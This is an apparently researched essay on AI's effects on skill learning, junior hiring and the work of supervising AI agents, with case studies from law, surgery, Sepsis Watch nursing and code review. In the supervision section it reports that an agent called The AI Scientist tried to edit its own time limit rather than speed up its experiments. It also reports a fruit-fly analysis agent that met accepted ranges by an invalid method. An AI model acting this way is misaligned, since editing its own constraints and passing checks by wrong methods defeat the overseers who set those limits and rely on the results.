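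Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether workers were learning or the AI was just doing the work by looking at their speed when the system that suggested replies broke down, which occasionally happened for a few minutes to a few hours. During these outages, workers who had used the system for only a month were not much faster than before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. The workers who had followed the suggestions most closely from the beginning improved during outages, while those who often departed from them didn't.

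The evidence has gaps. Brynjolfsson and colleagues knew only how long individual chats lasted, so they can't say whether workers also solved problems better without the AI. Outages were rare, and the estimates are noisy. Workers' chats also shortened by 15% to 25% during outages, compared with 10% to 15% when the AI was working. Losing a useful tool shouldn't make anyone faster, so the chats during outages probably differed from the others, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. The growth with experience is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that people learned something.

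Support workers learned by following an AI, while the engineers who relied on one learned little. One reason is that the support workers kept doing the job themselves. They followed only about 38% of the suggestions, and even on a normal day the system offered none in 30% to 40% of chats. When they did follow one, they immediately saw how the customer reacted. An engineer who has an assistant write her Trio code can see that it runs but learns little about why it works.

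They also had to learn different skills. A good reply to an angry customer is visible on the screen, and a worker can reuse it an hour later. The tool was trained on the firm's own conversations, so it in effect showed new workers how their best colleagues wrote, and their writing afterwards became more like those colleagues' writing. Debugging is harder to learn this way because finished code doesn't show the failed attempts that came before it.

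The results also depended on what help people had without AI. Before the AI system, workers got a short weekly coaching session, in which a manager might only tell them to handle chats faster. A tool that offers specific advice in every conversation can easily improve on that. The engineers in the other group had a well-designed exercise and time to work through it, which is much more than many new employees get.

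Evidence from chess supports the same interpretation. Yao cites research by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer replaced the opponent, so players still had to find every move themselves.

In a study by law professor Daniel Schwarcz and his colleagues, law students who first used AI to pull legal materials together did better later when they had to apply the rules without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's podcast page *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* The researchers had expected the opposite. Perhaps the AI gave students a clearer statement of the rules and left them the reasoning, but that is a guess.

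In *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, Autor (2025) preregistered a trial that gave some practising patent lawyers a specialised AI tool for drafting and criticising patent claims. According to Yao's summary of the results, the tool improved the lawyers' drafts over three months. On a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used the tool beat those who hadn't, but junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average. The juniors' scores were also more spread out, with more good results and more poor ones. The researchers think that some juniors learned faster with the tool while others relied on it instead of learning. If so, a firm that looks only at the average would conclude that the tool had no effect on its trainees and would miss the ones who were falling behind.

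### The cost of training falls on one firm and the benefit on many

Beginners in these experiments had work to practise on, but at a firm that gives its routine tasks to AI, they may have none. In Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026), Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, says that junior legal work has always had two purposes, billing and training. Clients paid for the document review, and the associate who did it learned how contracts can go wrong.

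A made-up example shows what happens when AI takes over a beginner's billable work. Suppose a junior lawyer costs a firm $100,000 a year and does routine work worth $90,000, so training her costs the firm $10,000. Once trained, she will be worth $120,000 more than her pay to whichever firm employs her, and she is as likely to leave as to stay. The firm can expect to get $60,000 back for its $10,000, so it hires her.

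Now an AI system does the same routine work for $20,000. The junior's work saves the firm only that much, so training her has a net cost of $80,000. The firm still expects to get back only $60,000, so it doesn't hire her. Training her would have gained the profession as a whole $40,000, because other firms would have received the other half of the expected benefit, another $60,000. When each firm makes this sensible choice, the profession ends up with too few experts.

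Economists' standard reply is that workers pay for training that is useful to many employers by accepting lower wages while they learn, as Gary Becker argued in *Human Capital* (1964). The junior in the example could make the firm willing to hire her by taking a pay cut of a little over $20,000. Some juniors would do that, but people with rent and student loans can only accept so large a cut. Juniors also used to offset the cost of their training by doing useful routine work, and AI reduces what that work is worth.

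Firms may also need fewer experts in future. If AI systems become good enough to do senior work reliably, training fewer people now will look sensible. And if AI shortens training, as it seems to have done in customer support, each expert will cost less to train. Both are plausible given how fast the systems are improving. But it takes many years to train a senior lawyer or a surgeon, so a profession that trains too few can't correct the mistake quickly. People who had never done the work would then be supervising AI, as Bainbridge feared would happen with the second generation of plant operators.

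Surgery has already had a version of this problem. Matthew Beane, who studies work and technology, spent two years observing operations at five American hospitals and interviewed people at 13 more for *Shadow Learning* (2019). In traditional open surgery, a senior surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so trainees take part from early on and do more as they improve. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon sits at a console and can do the whole operation alone, so the trainee mostly watches.

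Only a minority of the trainees became competent with the robot, largely by working around the official programme in ways that most trainees did not or could not. They specialised in robotic surgery early, and their general training suffered. They spent long hours on simulators and watching videos of operations. They found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although hospital rules and professional norms called for more.

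The surgeons did not want to stop anyone learning, but letting a slow trainee take over lengthens the operation and adds some risk for the patient, while the patients who would benefit from a better-trained surgeon may be years away and at another hospital. The robot wasn't AI, and the senior surgeon was still operating rather than delegating the work to a machine. But the trainees lost their practice because the expert no longer needed their help, and the same could happen to junior lawyers and programmers. Beane's successful trainees show that some determined beginners will find a way to learn, although a hospital would be unwise to rely on trainees breaking its rules.

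### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

In the United States, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6% to 12%. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites these figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which uses payroll records covering millions of workers. According to a 2025 market report mentioned by Axios, some law firms had slowed their hiring of associates or shrunk their summer programmes.

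It is much less certain that AI caused this. The number of young developers began to fall around the release of ChatGPT, but US interest rates had also risen steeply during 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. A change in US tax law that year also made software development more expensive. Comparing workers at the same firm rules out the explanation that young people worked for weaker companies, but not an ordinary hiring freeze, which shrinks the youngest group first because few people join it while those already in it turn 26 and leave.

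The timing also fits the AI explanation poorly. Chatbots could write snippets in early 2023, but agents that could do a junior's whole task came later. Firms may have held back in anticipation of those agents, but if AI is the main cause, the gap should have widened fastest once agents were in common use. It should also be widest in the firms that delegate most to AI, but payroll records alone can't show which firms those are.

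Payroll records also can't show what the remaining juniors are learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that firms and AI companies collect vast amounts of data on how people use the skills they have, but very little on whether new people are acquiring them. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups over short periods. A firm could keep hiring as many graduates as before, see their output rise every quarter, and discover only after promoting them that they can't judge whether a contract is sound.

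## What does the work of supervising and tuning AI consist of?

By the time someone checks a contract or a code change that an AI system produced, people have usually done other work on it. Somebody decided to delegate the task, described it and gave the system access to what it needed. Some of this work depends mainly on domain expertise, which is knowledge of the task itself. Some depends on knowledge of the system, including what it can do, how it tends to fail and how to control it. For an engineer who has an agent repair the broken export button, the tasks are roughly these:

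| Task | What the engineer does | Knowledge it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to delegate | Gives the agent the button but keeps the payment code for herself | Both |
| Specifying | States what the exported file must contain | Domain |
| Supplying context | Points the agent to the complaint and to an earlier repair that didn't hold | Domain |
| Setting permissions | Lets the agent edit the export code but not open customer records | System |
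| Monitoring | Notices that the agent keeps retrying a step that fails | System |
| Checking | Exports a file and compares it with the original data | Domain |
| Repairing | Corrects a date format that the agent got wrong | Domain |
| Handling exceptions | Sorts out the one customer whose old data the new code can't read | Domain |
| Tuning | Adds a test that will fail if the date format is ever wrong again | Both |

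Choosing what to delegate often means splitting a task. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an MIT study of more than 20 companies, describes a technology firm that had a language model sort customers' questions but sent fixed replies, because the firm couldn't predict exactly what the model would write. At an insurance company, staff proposed more than 300 uses for generative AI in 2023, and the company adopted about 30. Armstrong and Shah found that people across these companies were moving from carrying out tasks to supervising them. They mostly interviewed managers, though, and Google paid for part of the research, so the study is better evidence of what companies were trying to do than of how the work felt to their staff.

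*The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, groups the tasks into steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it runs and auditing its work afterwards. Passi and Singh think that companies building agents have focused on ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval requests, and have done much less to help people understand what the agent is doing. People need that understanding to judge when to intervene.

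### A nurse's shift

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, supervising an AI system became a separate role. The hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, which uses deep learning to estimate each emergency department patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that is treatable but often hard to recognise early. The system updates its estimates every hour, and a rapid response nurse monitors them from another part of the hospital.

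Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019, a few months after the launch, for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. Together, their accounts describe a shift like this one.

The nurse has a tablet that shows every emergency patient as a coloured card. Black means the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis, while red, orange and yellow mean high, medium and low risk. When a red card appears, she opens the patient's record and reads the complaint, medical history, laboratory values, vital signs and medication, paying particular attention to the emergency staff's notes. If the patient has only just arrived, the record may be nearly empty, so she may wait for more information before she calls anyone. Waiting shortens the early warning the system was meant to give.

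Before she phones, she looks for other flagged patients in the same part of the department so she can discuss them all in one call. She avoids calling just before a shift change. When the physician answers, she asks whether it is a good time. She mentions something from the record, such as the antibiotics he has already ordered, to show that she has read it, and asks whether he is thinking of sepsis. If he is resuscitating someone, she may not reach him for an hour or two.

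If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse watches the record to see whether his team orders and completes each treatment step, and follows up if one is missing. If he disagrees, she usually accepts his judgement, because he has seen the patient and she hasn't. He may also ask why the system flagged this patient, and she can't tell him because it gives no reasons. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," says Dina Sarro, one of the Duke nurses, in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

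The calls were less welcome to the physicians who received them. One told Sandhu that every call disrupted his work, and that calls were even less useful when he learned nothing new from them. Another noticed that whenever he ordered blood cultures, he got a call about an hour later. The model apparently weighted the order heavily, but he had placed it because he was already considering infection.

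The nurse spends most of the shift monitoring and checking. A team of clinicians, administrators and data scientists has already decided what to delegate to the AI and when nurses should call. In a small firm, one person might do all of this.

### Work that nobody had planned

Duke's plan covered who should call whom, but not how a nurse should persuade a busy physician, who outranks her and may never have met her, to consider a warning from a model that neither of them understands. Elish and Watkins, who studied the same system in *Repairing Innovation*, call this repair work, because a new system disrupts working relationships that someone has to mend before the system is useful. At Duke, nurses did most of this work, which Elish and Watkins argue often stays hidden and undervalued.

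Part of the work was emotional labour, which means managing feelings as part of a job. Sepsis Watch reversed the usual hierarchy, since nurses now called senior physicians to suggest a diagnosis (Royer, 2020, in a summary also titled *Repairing Innovation*). According to Sandhu, some physicians worried at first that a patient might sue them if they declined treatment and sepsis developed later. MIT reports that physicians felt the tool was overriding them, and that changing the procedure helped where a technical change would not have. The nurses took care to protect the doctors' autonomy.

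Better planning could have spared the nurses some of this work. Physicians had learned about the programme from staff meetings and emails, while the nurses had extensive in-person training. But the phone calls were part of what made the system work, because physicians told Sandhu that they were more likely to ignore automated alerts in the patient record, while a colleague's call got their attention at once.

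The nurses' calls may even have mattered more than the model. Hospital managers said care had improved dramatically, but Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether this was because the calls kept sepsis on physicians' minds. One physician said he or she became more vigilant after imagining the nurses upstairs "looking down on me." A hospital could test this by having nurses base some calls on simple written criteria and others on the model's score.

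Four of the fifteen people Sandhu interviewed had helped develop Sepsis Watch, and several of Sandhu's co-authors were inventors of the model, so the interviews may make the system look better than it seemed to most staff. They are still more informative about daily work than most research on AI supervision, because they record what people did in situations the plan didn't cover.

### What a supervisor has to know

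Sepsis Watch only ranks patients by risk. An agent that carries out a whole analysis is harder to supervise, because it can reach an acceptable answer by an unacceptable method. Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those figures across the group. Its results fell within the laboratory's accepted range, but the researchers checked its method and found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average.

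Checking the final figures would not have revealed this mistake. Reading the agent's steps would have helped only a reader who knew why biologists measure each fly separately.

Another of the agent's tasks was to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. To check this work, Ryo, the lead researcher, needs to know about both flies and programming languages. Ryo starts by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. A biologist can see within seconds if this pattern is missing, which would mean something has gone wrong. But the plot can look fine even when every label is off by one video frame. This can happen when an agent moves data between Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one, without adjusting for the difference.

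Knowledge of the system matters most in setting permissions. Passi and Singh give the example of The AI Scientist, a program from Sakana AI that runs its own experiments. Its developers had limited how long an experiment could take. When experiments ran over, the program tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who knows that agents can do this will put the limit where the agent can't change it, while a biologist new to agents might reasonably assume that setting a limit was enough.

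Supervisors also have to decide how much to read. In one study that Passi and Singh cite, researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words. Anyone checking the answer would do better to ignore the messages and look up the birthplaces. This wouldn't work for the fruit flies, because nobody can look up the right answer and the reliability of the result depends on the method.

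Domain expertise seems harder to do without than AI skills. Armstrong and Shah describe staff at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb who assemble applications for drug approval. A novice could do this work with help from human experts she trusted, but she couldn't tell whether an AI system's draft was reliable. Many of the companies assumed that their staff would need AI skills, but Armstrong and Shah found it unclear what those skills were. Similarly, in the earlier experiment, skilled programmers caught more of an agent's errors, but people who often used agents did not.

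The Duke nurses had a similar view. They thought a Sepsis Watch nurse needed clinical judgement and familiarity with sepsis but not strong computer skills, and that someone who didn't know sepsis well might rely too heavily on the model. However, they used a simple app that other people had built. They said they didn't know enough to assess whether the model was valid, which anyone tuning it would have needed to be able to do.

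### How it differs from managing people

Like people who supervise AI, managers choose what to delegate, explain the task and check the results, so one might expect a good manager to supervise AI well. Sometimes the two jobs are nearly the same. Before generative AI, the hospital network Mass General Brigham tried sending recordings of patient visits to an outside office, whose staff turned them into notes for the doctor to approve. A language model can take over the transcription, but the doctor still has to read and approve the note.

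In the fruit-fly task, by contrast, a trained laboratory assistant would know that one fly can't represent the whole group, and would probably ask if she were unsure. An agent may fill a gap in its instructions without mentioning it. An employee also remembers being corrected, whereas an agent may repeat its mistake in the next session unless its supervisor tunes it. The correction then affects every later task, including those where it does harm.

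Managers often supervise specialists who know more than they do. They can rely partly on the specialists' training, professional standards and wish to keep their jobs. An AI agent has no career to protect, so its supervisor needs more of the expertise herself. At Duke, skills learned from managing people were still valuable, but the nurses used them in dealing with physicians.

### Choosing an alert threshold

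Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen 10,000 patients for an illness that 100 of them have. The model gives each patient a score, and the hospital chooses the score at which a nurse receives an alert. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients who trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who don't. Each alert takes a nurse ten minutes to deal with.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
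|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| Ill patients flagged | 90 | 75 |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 25 |
| False alerts | 990 | 297 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 8% | 20% |
| Nurses' time | 180 hours | 62 hours |

The lower threshold finds 15 more ill patients but takes nurses another 118 hours, or nearly eight hours for each additional patient. A hospital may well accept that for sepsis, but probably not for a mild illness that doctors would notice the next day anyway. A data scientist can work out the figures in the table, but choosing between the thresholds requires someone who knows what happens to a patient the model misses and what else the nurses would do with the time.

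The lower threshold also finds more ill patients only if nurses can get through enough of the alerts. If they have 90 hours, they can deal with 540 of the 1,080 alerts and will find about 45 ill patients if they take the alerts in no particular order. With the higher threshold, they have time for every alert and find 75. The lower threshold does better only if they have more than 150 hours. They could start with the highest scores, but that would amount to raising the threshold. A manager who lowers the threshold for safety without adding staff may therefore cause nurses to miss more ill patients.

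Another hospital can't simply copy the setting. If 2,000 of the 10,000 patients were ill, the lower threshold would produce 1,800 correct alerts and 800 false ones, so most alerts would be correct even though the model was no better. The nurses would need more than 430 hours to deal with all 2,600 alerts.

Changing a model's alert threshold trades missed patients against false alerts, but other kinds of tuning can reduce the work without that trade-off. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to call physicians who had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. This removed some of the calls that annoyed physicians most, without requiring a change to the threshold.

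A team can also change what the model predicts. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a hospital team that adjusted a model to focus on transfers to intensive care and other signs of decline. Among 963 patients with scores close to the high-risk threshold, the team reported 10.4% fewer of these events. That result also reflects how doctors and nurses responded to the warnings, so it doesn't show how much the adjustment contributed.

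Tuning a generative system can take many rounds. Bristol Myers Squibb was ready to give up on its tool for drug applications until it set up a programme in which teams improved their tools over two-week periods. The fruit-fly laboratory has a similar task with its tests. The researchers could stop an agent from passing with only one fly by using data in which the flies move at very different speeds, or by requiring a separate average for each fly. They would then need to rerun their older tests, because an instruction that fixes one error can cause another.

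### Several agents at once

A person supervising one AI agent can start another while the first works. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, observed people doing this at a US technology company with about 200 employees. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports that they spent two days a week there from April to December 2025 and interviewed about forty people. In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026) in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, they describe employees writing code by hand while AI produced an alternative version, running several agents in parallel and reviving tasks they had long put off. The employees did this partly because they felt they had a "partner".

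Counts, who wrote about the study for the university, says the employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to. They didn't end up with more free time. Willison says his experience is similar and that the productivity boost is exhausting.

In the article excerpted in beSpacific's *AI Doesn't Reduce Work* (2026), Ranganathan and Ye conclude that AI consistently intensified work, but they call their research "in-progress." They studied a single company, so they can't rule out other reasons for a busier year. Many employees took on the extra work voluntarily, so they may have enjoyed it, at least at first. The problem is harder to spot when the work is voluntary, because a manager who didn't assign it may not know how much there is.

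Running several agents also means more interruptions, which Simkute and colleagues list among the main reasons people lose productivity with generative AI. Whenever an agent finishes or gets stuck, its supervisor has to stop what she is doing and remember what she asked for before she can judge the result. With five agents, she may spend much of the day doing this.

*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers about mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of AI users said they had experienced this fatigue, and that those using several tools or overseeing several agents were most at risk. Fortune (2026) reports that workers whose AI tasks required more oversight, such as reading and interpreting a model's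 text, reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload.

These results are less alarming than the name suggests. Respondents were asked whether they had ever felt this way, and most AI users had not. People with demanding jobs may both oversee more AI and feel more tired, so the survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. It also compared people who did more oversight with people who did less, so it doesn't show whether supervising AI is more tiring than doing the same work by hand. Some of the researchers work for Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI.

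Fatigue also varied by occupation. ITPro reports that 26% of people in marketing had experienced it, compared with 18% in software development and about 9% in management. Managers may use AI less, or their staff may do most of the checking for them. If the second explanation is right, the people deciding how many agents each employee should run will underestimate how tiring the work is.

The article excerpted in beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) notes that some ways of using AI can reduce burnout. Many hospitals adopted AI hoping to do this by sparing doctors the hours they spend at home on patient notes and messages. But *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) argues that the risk of burnout often rises when a hospital adds AI without redesigning the work around it. The hospital at Duke, by contrast, gave the job of making the calls to particular nurses instead of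 expecting emergency staff to fit it in.

### Recognition, pay and training

IBM's Institute for Business Value surveyed 8,800 employees and 1,500 senior HR executives in 2026. People Matters reports that four in five of the executives believed AI creates "invisible work", such as checking outputs, correcting errors, supplying context and managing exceptions. Among employees, 42% said AI increases their workload or creates extra tasks that often go unrecognised. Only 26% of organisations clearly defined which tasks people lead, which they do with AI's help and which AI carries out.

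Organisations that defined these roles reported an 18% reduction in risk and a 20% improvement in quality. IBM sells AI systems and advice on using them, so it benefits if companies conclude that they need help organising this work. The improvements may also come from better management generally, since a company that defines its tasks carefully probably does other things carefully too. The figures on extra work are more believable because they do little to promote AI. But the employees' answers combine heavier workloads with unrecognised tasks, so they don't show how many people do checking that their employer overlooks.

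Some companies reward producing work with AI more clearly than checking it. Bedard and colleagues write that firms measure how much text employees process with AI models and treat it as a sign of performance. They also report that Meta counts lines of AI-generated code when it assesses engineers. An engineer who rejects a bad change, or replaces 200 generated lines with 20 better ones, could look less productive by this measure. The measure also encourages everyone else to produce more code for her to review.

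There is little direct evidence on pay. Among supervisors of older automated systems, Armstrong and Shah find that operators in nuclear power and aerospace tend to be well paid, while people who oversee automated factory machines often earn less. Armstrong and Shah expect a similar range of jobs with generative AI. Pay probably depends on how much expertise the supervisor needs and how much damage an error can do, and both are high in medicine and law. But even there, repair work may bring no extra pay, because it isn't in anyone's job description. Royer concludes that health workers deserve proper compensation for the new expertise they need to work with such systems.

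Training varies just as much. The insurance company in the MIT study gave thousands of employees access to its AI platform after a ten-minute tutorial on using it securely. That may be enough time to learn how to open the tool and what data to keep out of it, but employees can't learn to recognise a bad assessment of a building's fire risk in ten minutes. In IBM's survey, 71% of the executives called the ability to supervise, validate and override AI the workforce's most essential skill. To build that skill, they will have to train people in the work that AI now does, and Armstrong and Shah recommend investing more in domain experts for the same reason.

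### Can supervising AI be better work?

The Duke nurses took pride in their new role and enjoyed investigating a patient's record to see whether the model was right. One said she would rather do this than turn and clean patients on a ward, because it let her use her mind "in a different way".

Others in the MIT study had similar experiences. An engineering director had AI write unit tests, small checks on individual parts of a program, which he had dreaded writing himself. A mechanical engineer who needed to program electronics had tried to learn from online forums, where people were rude to him. An AI tool gave him cheerful answers, and he could build prototypes he couldn't have built before. Besides working faster, these people could spend more time on the parts of their work they liked or do things they couldn't do before.

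Armstrong and Shah distinguish tedious review from work in which people interpret information and solve problems, which takes more skill and holds their attention better. A nurse with a red card has a question she can investigate using her own knowledge, and she may later find out whether she was right. A clerk who approves hundreds of nearly identical product descriptions has little to investigate. If an AI system's output becomes almost always correct, the nurse's job could become more like the clerk's.

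A financial company told Armstrong and Shah that it associated generative AI with less collaboration among its teams. Staff preparing a proposal used to consult colleagues who knew about each part, but an AI tool can now draft those parts from old documents. This saves the colleagues time, but people also learned from one another in those conversations, and some workers will miss the social contact.

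The nurses' enthusiasm may not be typical either. Several had helped to design the programme, and they advised recruiting only people who wanted the role. The nurse who was glad to leave the ward was also comparing her new work with turning and cleaning patients, which someone else presumably still had to do.

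## When does checking cost more than delegation saves?

An engineer who has an agent repair the export button saves the time the repair would have taken her, but she spends time describing the job, checking the result and fixing the agent's mistakes. A small model helps to show when delegating saves her time overall.

Let p be the chance that the agent's work contains an error, and q the chance that a check finds it. A check costs C, fixing an error costs F, and an error that nobody catches costs L. If the engineer doesn't check, she can expect a loss of p × L. If she does, she always pays C. She also pays F when she finds an error, which happens with probability p × q, and L still follows when she misses one, with probability p × (1 − q). Comparing the two totals, checking pays when

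p × q × (L − F) > C

Suppose a check takes 15 minutes and finds 80% of errors, a fix takes 30 minutes, and a missed error wastes a total of 200 minutes for the people it affects. Checking saves time overall only if the probability of an error, p, is above 15 ÷ (0.8 × (200 − 30)), or about 11%.

Below that rate, skipping the check is sensible even though more errors get through. Suppose a new version of the agent makes errors in 10% of changes instead of 12%. The engineer used to check every change, and 2.4% went out with an error. With the new version she stops checking, so that share rises to 10%. Yet the average time lost per change falls from about 23 minutes to 20. A rise in missed errors therefore doesn't prove that a company checks too little.

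An 80% success rate is optimistic, since the programmers who worked with a faulty agent resolved only about 40% of its silent defects. At a 40% success rate, checking is worthwhile only when p is above 22%.

By the same numbers, some repairs aren't worth delegating at all. If the agent makes errors in 30% of changes, she loses an average of 34 minutes to checking, fixing and missed errors, and describing the job might add five. Delegation therefore saves time on a repair that would take her an hour by hand, but loses time on a half-hour repair that she would get right herself.

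### When somebody else pays for the error

So far the engineer has counted every minute that an error costs anyone. Suppose she bears only 50 of the 200 minutes, and the rest falls on customers, support staff and whoever repairs the code next year. For her, checking pays only if p is above 15 ÷ (0.8 × 20), or about 94%. At an error rate of 30%, these are the average costs per change:

| | To everyone, including her | To the engineer |
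|---|---|---|
| Without a check | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |
| With a check | 34 minutes | 25 minutes |

She would lose 10 minutes by checking and save other people 36, so she stops, although everyone together would be better off if she carried on. She is alert, knows the error rate and has done the sum correctly, so her decision doesn't depend on inattention or automation bias, and a course on how AI fails wouldn't change her mind. A quicker check might. If a good test cut the check to two minutes, checking would save her time on average whenever p is above 12.5%.

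Scientific American reports two similar cases. Engineers end up helping colleagues who have used AI to build incomplete software, and some open-source projects are receiving more low-quality AI-written submissions, which take up their core developers' time. Submitters lose little if the developers reject their code.

Most professionals are less selfish than the engineer in the example. They care about their colleagues and their reputation, so they feel a larger share of the loss. A lawyer who could lose her licence over an invented citation may even have more at stake than her client, and so check more than is worthwhile for the two of them together.

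### Three ways to work

The small model mostly assumes that the engineer has delegated. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) makes delegation a choice too. The worker picks d, the probability that she gives a task to the AI, and s, the effort she puts into checking, both between 0 and 1. Workers differ in two abilities: α, how reliably a given amount of checking effort finds the AI's errors, and β, how easily they can do the task by hand.

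If the worker gets a task right with probability p_w and the AI with probability p_a, and a check finds an error with probability φ(s), the chance that the final result is right is

(1 − d) × p_w + d × [p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w]

The last term covers errors that the worker finds and corrects by redoing the task herself. She chooses d and s by weighing her stake in success against her effort. The institution has more at stake in the result than she does and bears only part of the burden of her effort. Huang and colleagues define a worker's quality as the value of her choices to the institution.

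Her payoff changes in a straight line with d, so she delegates either everything or nothing. This gives three regions:

- Manual work, for people who are quick by hand and poor at checking.
- Unchecked delegation, for people who are slow by hand and poor at checking.
- Checked delegation, for people who check well enough to make it worth the effort.

A small change in ability or in the AI can move someone across a boundary, and her behaviour then changes abruptly.

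In the paper's main illustration, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65%. A success is worth 14 points more than a failure to the worker and 26 more to the institution. Suppose the worker is quick by hand (β = 0.8) and poor at checking (α = 0.1). Doing a task herself takes 1 point of effort. Delegating it unchecked would save that point but lose her 1.4 points through lower accuracy, so she works by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating loses her only 0.7 points, so she delegates everything and checks nothing. Her success rate then falls from 75% to 70%, and her value to the institution falls from 7.2 to 6.2, below the 6.4 that the illustration requires of a qualified worker.

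Better checking can also make results worse. A worker with β = 0.75 does the task by hand when her checking skill, α, is 0.24. At 0.26 she slightly prefers to delegate and check, but she catches only about 23% of the AI's errors, and her results drop from 75% right to 71%. The institution gains from her delegating only once α reaches about 0.39. A training course that made her slightly better at checking would therefore leave the institution worse off, while a longer course could benefit it.

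Both examples require the AI to be less accurate than the worker. Once it matches her accuracy, even unchecked delegation does no harm on average. AI may reach that point quickly on many tasks, although people will presumably then delegate harder ones.

The workers who do worse are also unusual, because they are good at the task but bad at checking it. Huang and colleagues treat the two abilities as separate, but the same experience probably builds both. For example, more skilled programmers found more of the planted defects. If the abilities usually go together, quality will fall for fewer workers. The model also holds both abilities fixed, so workers in it don't learn from checking or lose skill by delegating.

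Two other assumptions make checking look better than it is. The first is that a check never leads the worker to reject correct work. The second is that when she redoes a task the AI got wrong, she is as likely to succeed as on any other task. In practice, the tasks the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

Huang and colleagues relax many of their assumptions, including the all-or-nothing choice, and the main pattern still holds in their examples. Harmful delegation becomes more common when workers overestimate the AI. It also becomes more common when their time is limited, because some people no longer have time to do the task by hand and aren't good enough at checking for it to be worthwhile. Paying workers directly for checking reduces the problem, but the employer must be able to see how carefully they check.

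The paper has little empirical content. Huang and colleagues apply the model to one clinician reading chest X-rays, who correctly judged all 14 possible findings in 17 of 38 cases alone and in 15 of 38 with AI. The clinician took about a third less time with AI, which on its own got 14 of the 38 cases fully right. The two-case difference in the clinician's results could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to fit the model to data, not to test it. They show that careful, well-informed people could produce worse work with a better tool, but not how many people are in that position.

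### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that ran short of people to check its code. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the shared code. The researchers had records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

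Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. He et al. compared developers with coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI increased pull requests by about 46%. Some other methods gave smaller and less certain effects.

The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

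| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. The small model roughly predicts this. A fifteen-minute review holds up more work when twice as many changes are waiting, so C rises. If C doubles, a check is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 22%, instead of 11%. A reviewer also has less reason than the author to count the full loss from an error, because the change isn't hers.

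It's harder to say whether the company checked too little. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written change than after other changes, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same margin. The extra bug fixes therefore seem to reflect developers being busier in general.

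Perhaps the reviews that people skipped would rarely have found anything serious. The automated reviewers may have caught as much as the humans would have. Or errors may take longer than a couple of weeks to cause trouble. He and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities and claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality.

Automated review saves less human time than you would expect from the coverage figures, because someone still has to judge its comments. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of the developers surveyed said they check whether AI comments on a pull request are valid. The small model also leaves out what reviewers learn about the program by reading changes to it.

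The company gave developers unlimited access to AI tools and had many new code repositories, so it isn't typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, a share that barely changed from early 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it.

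### From code to released software

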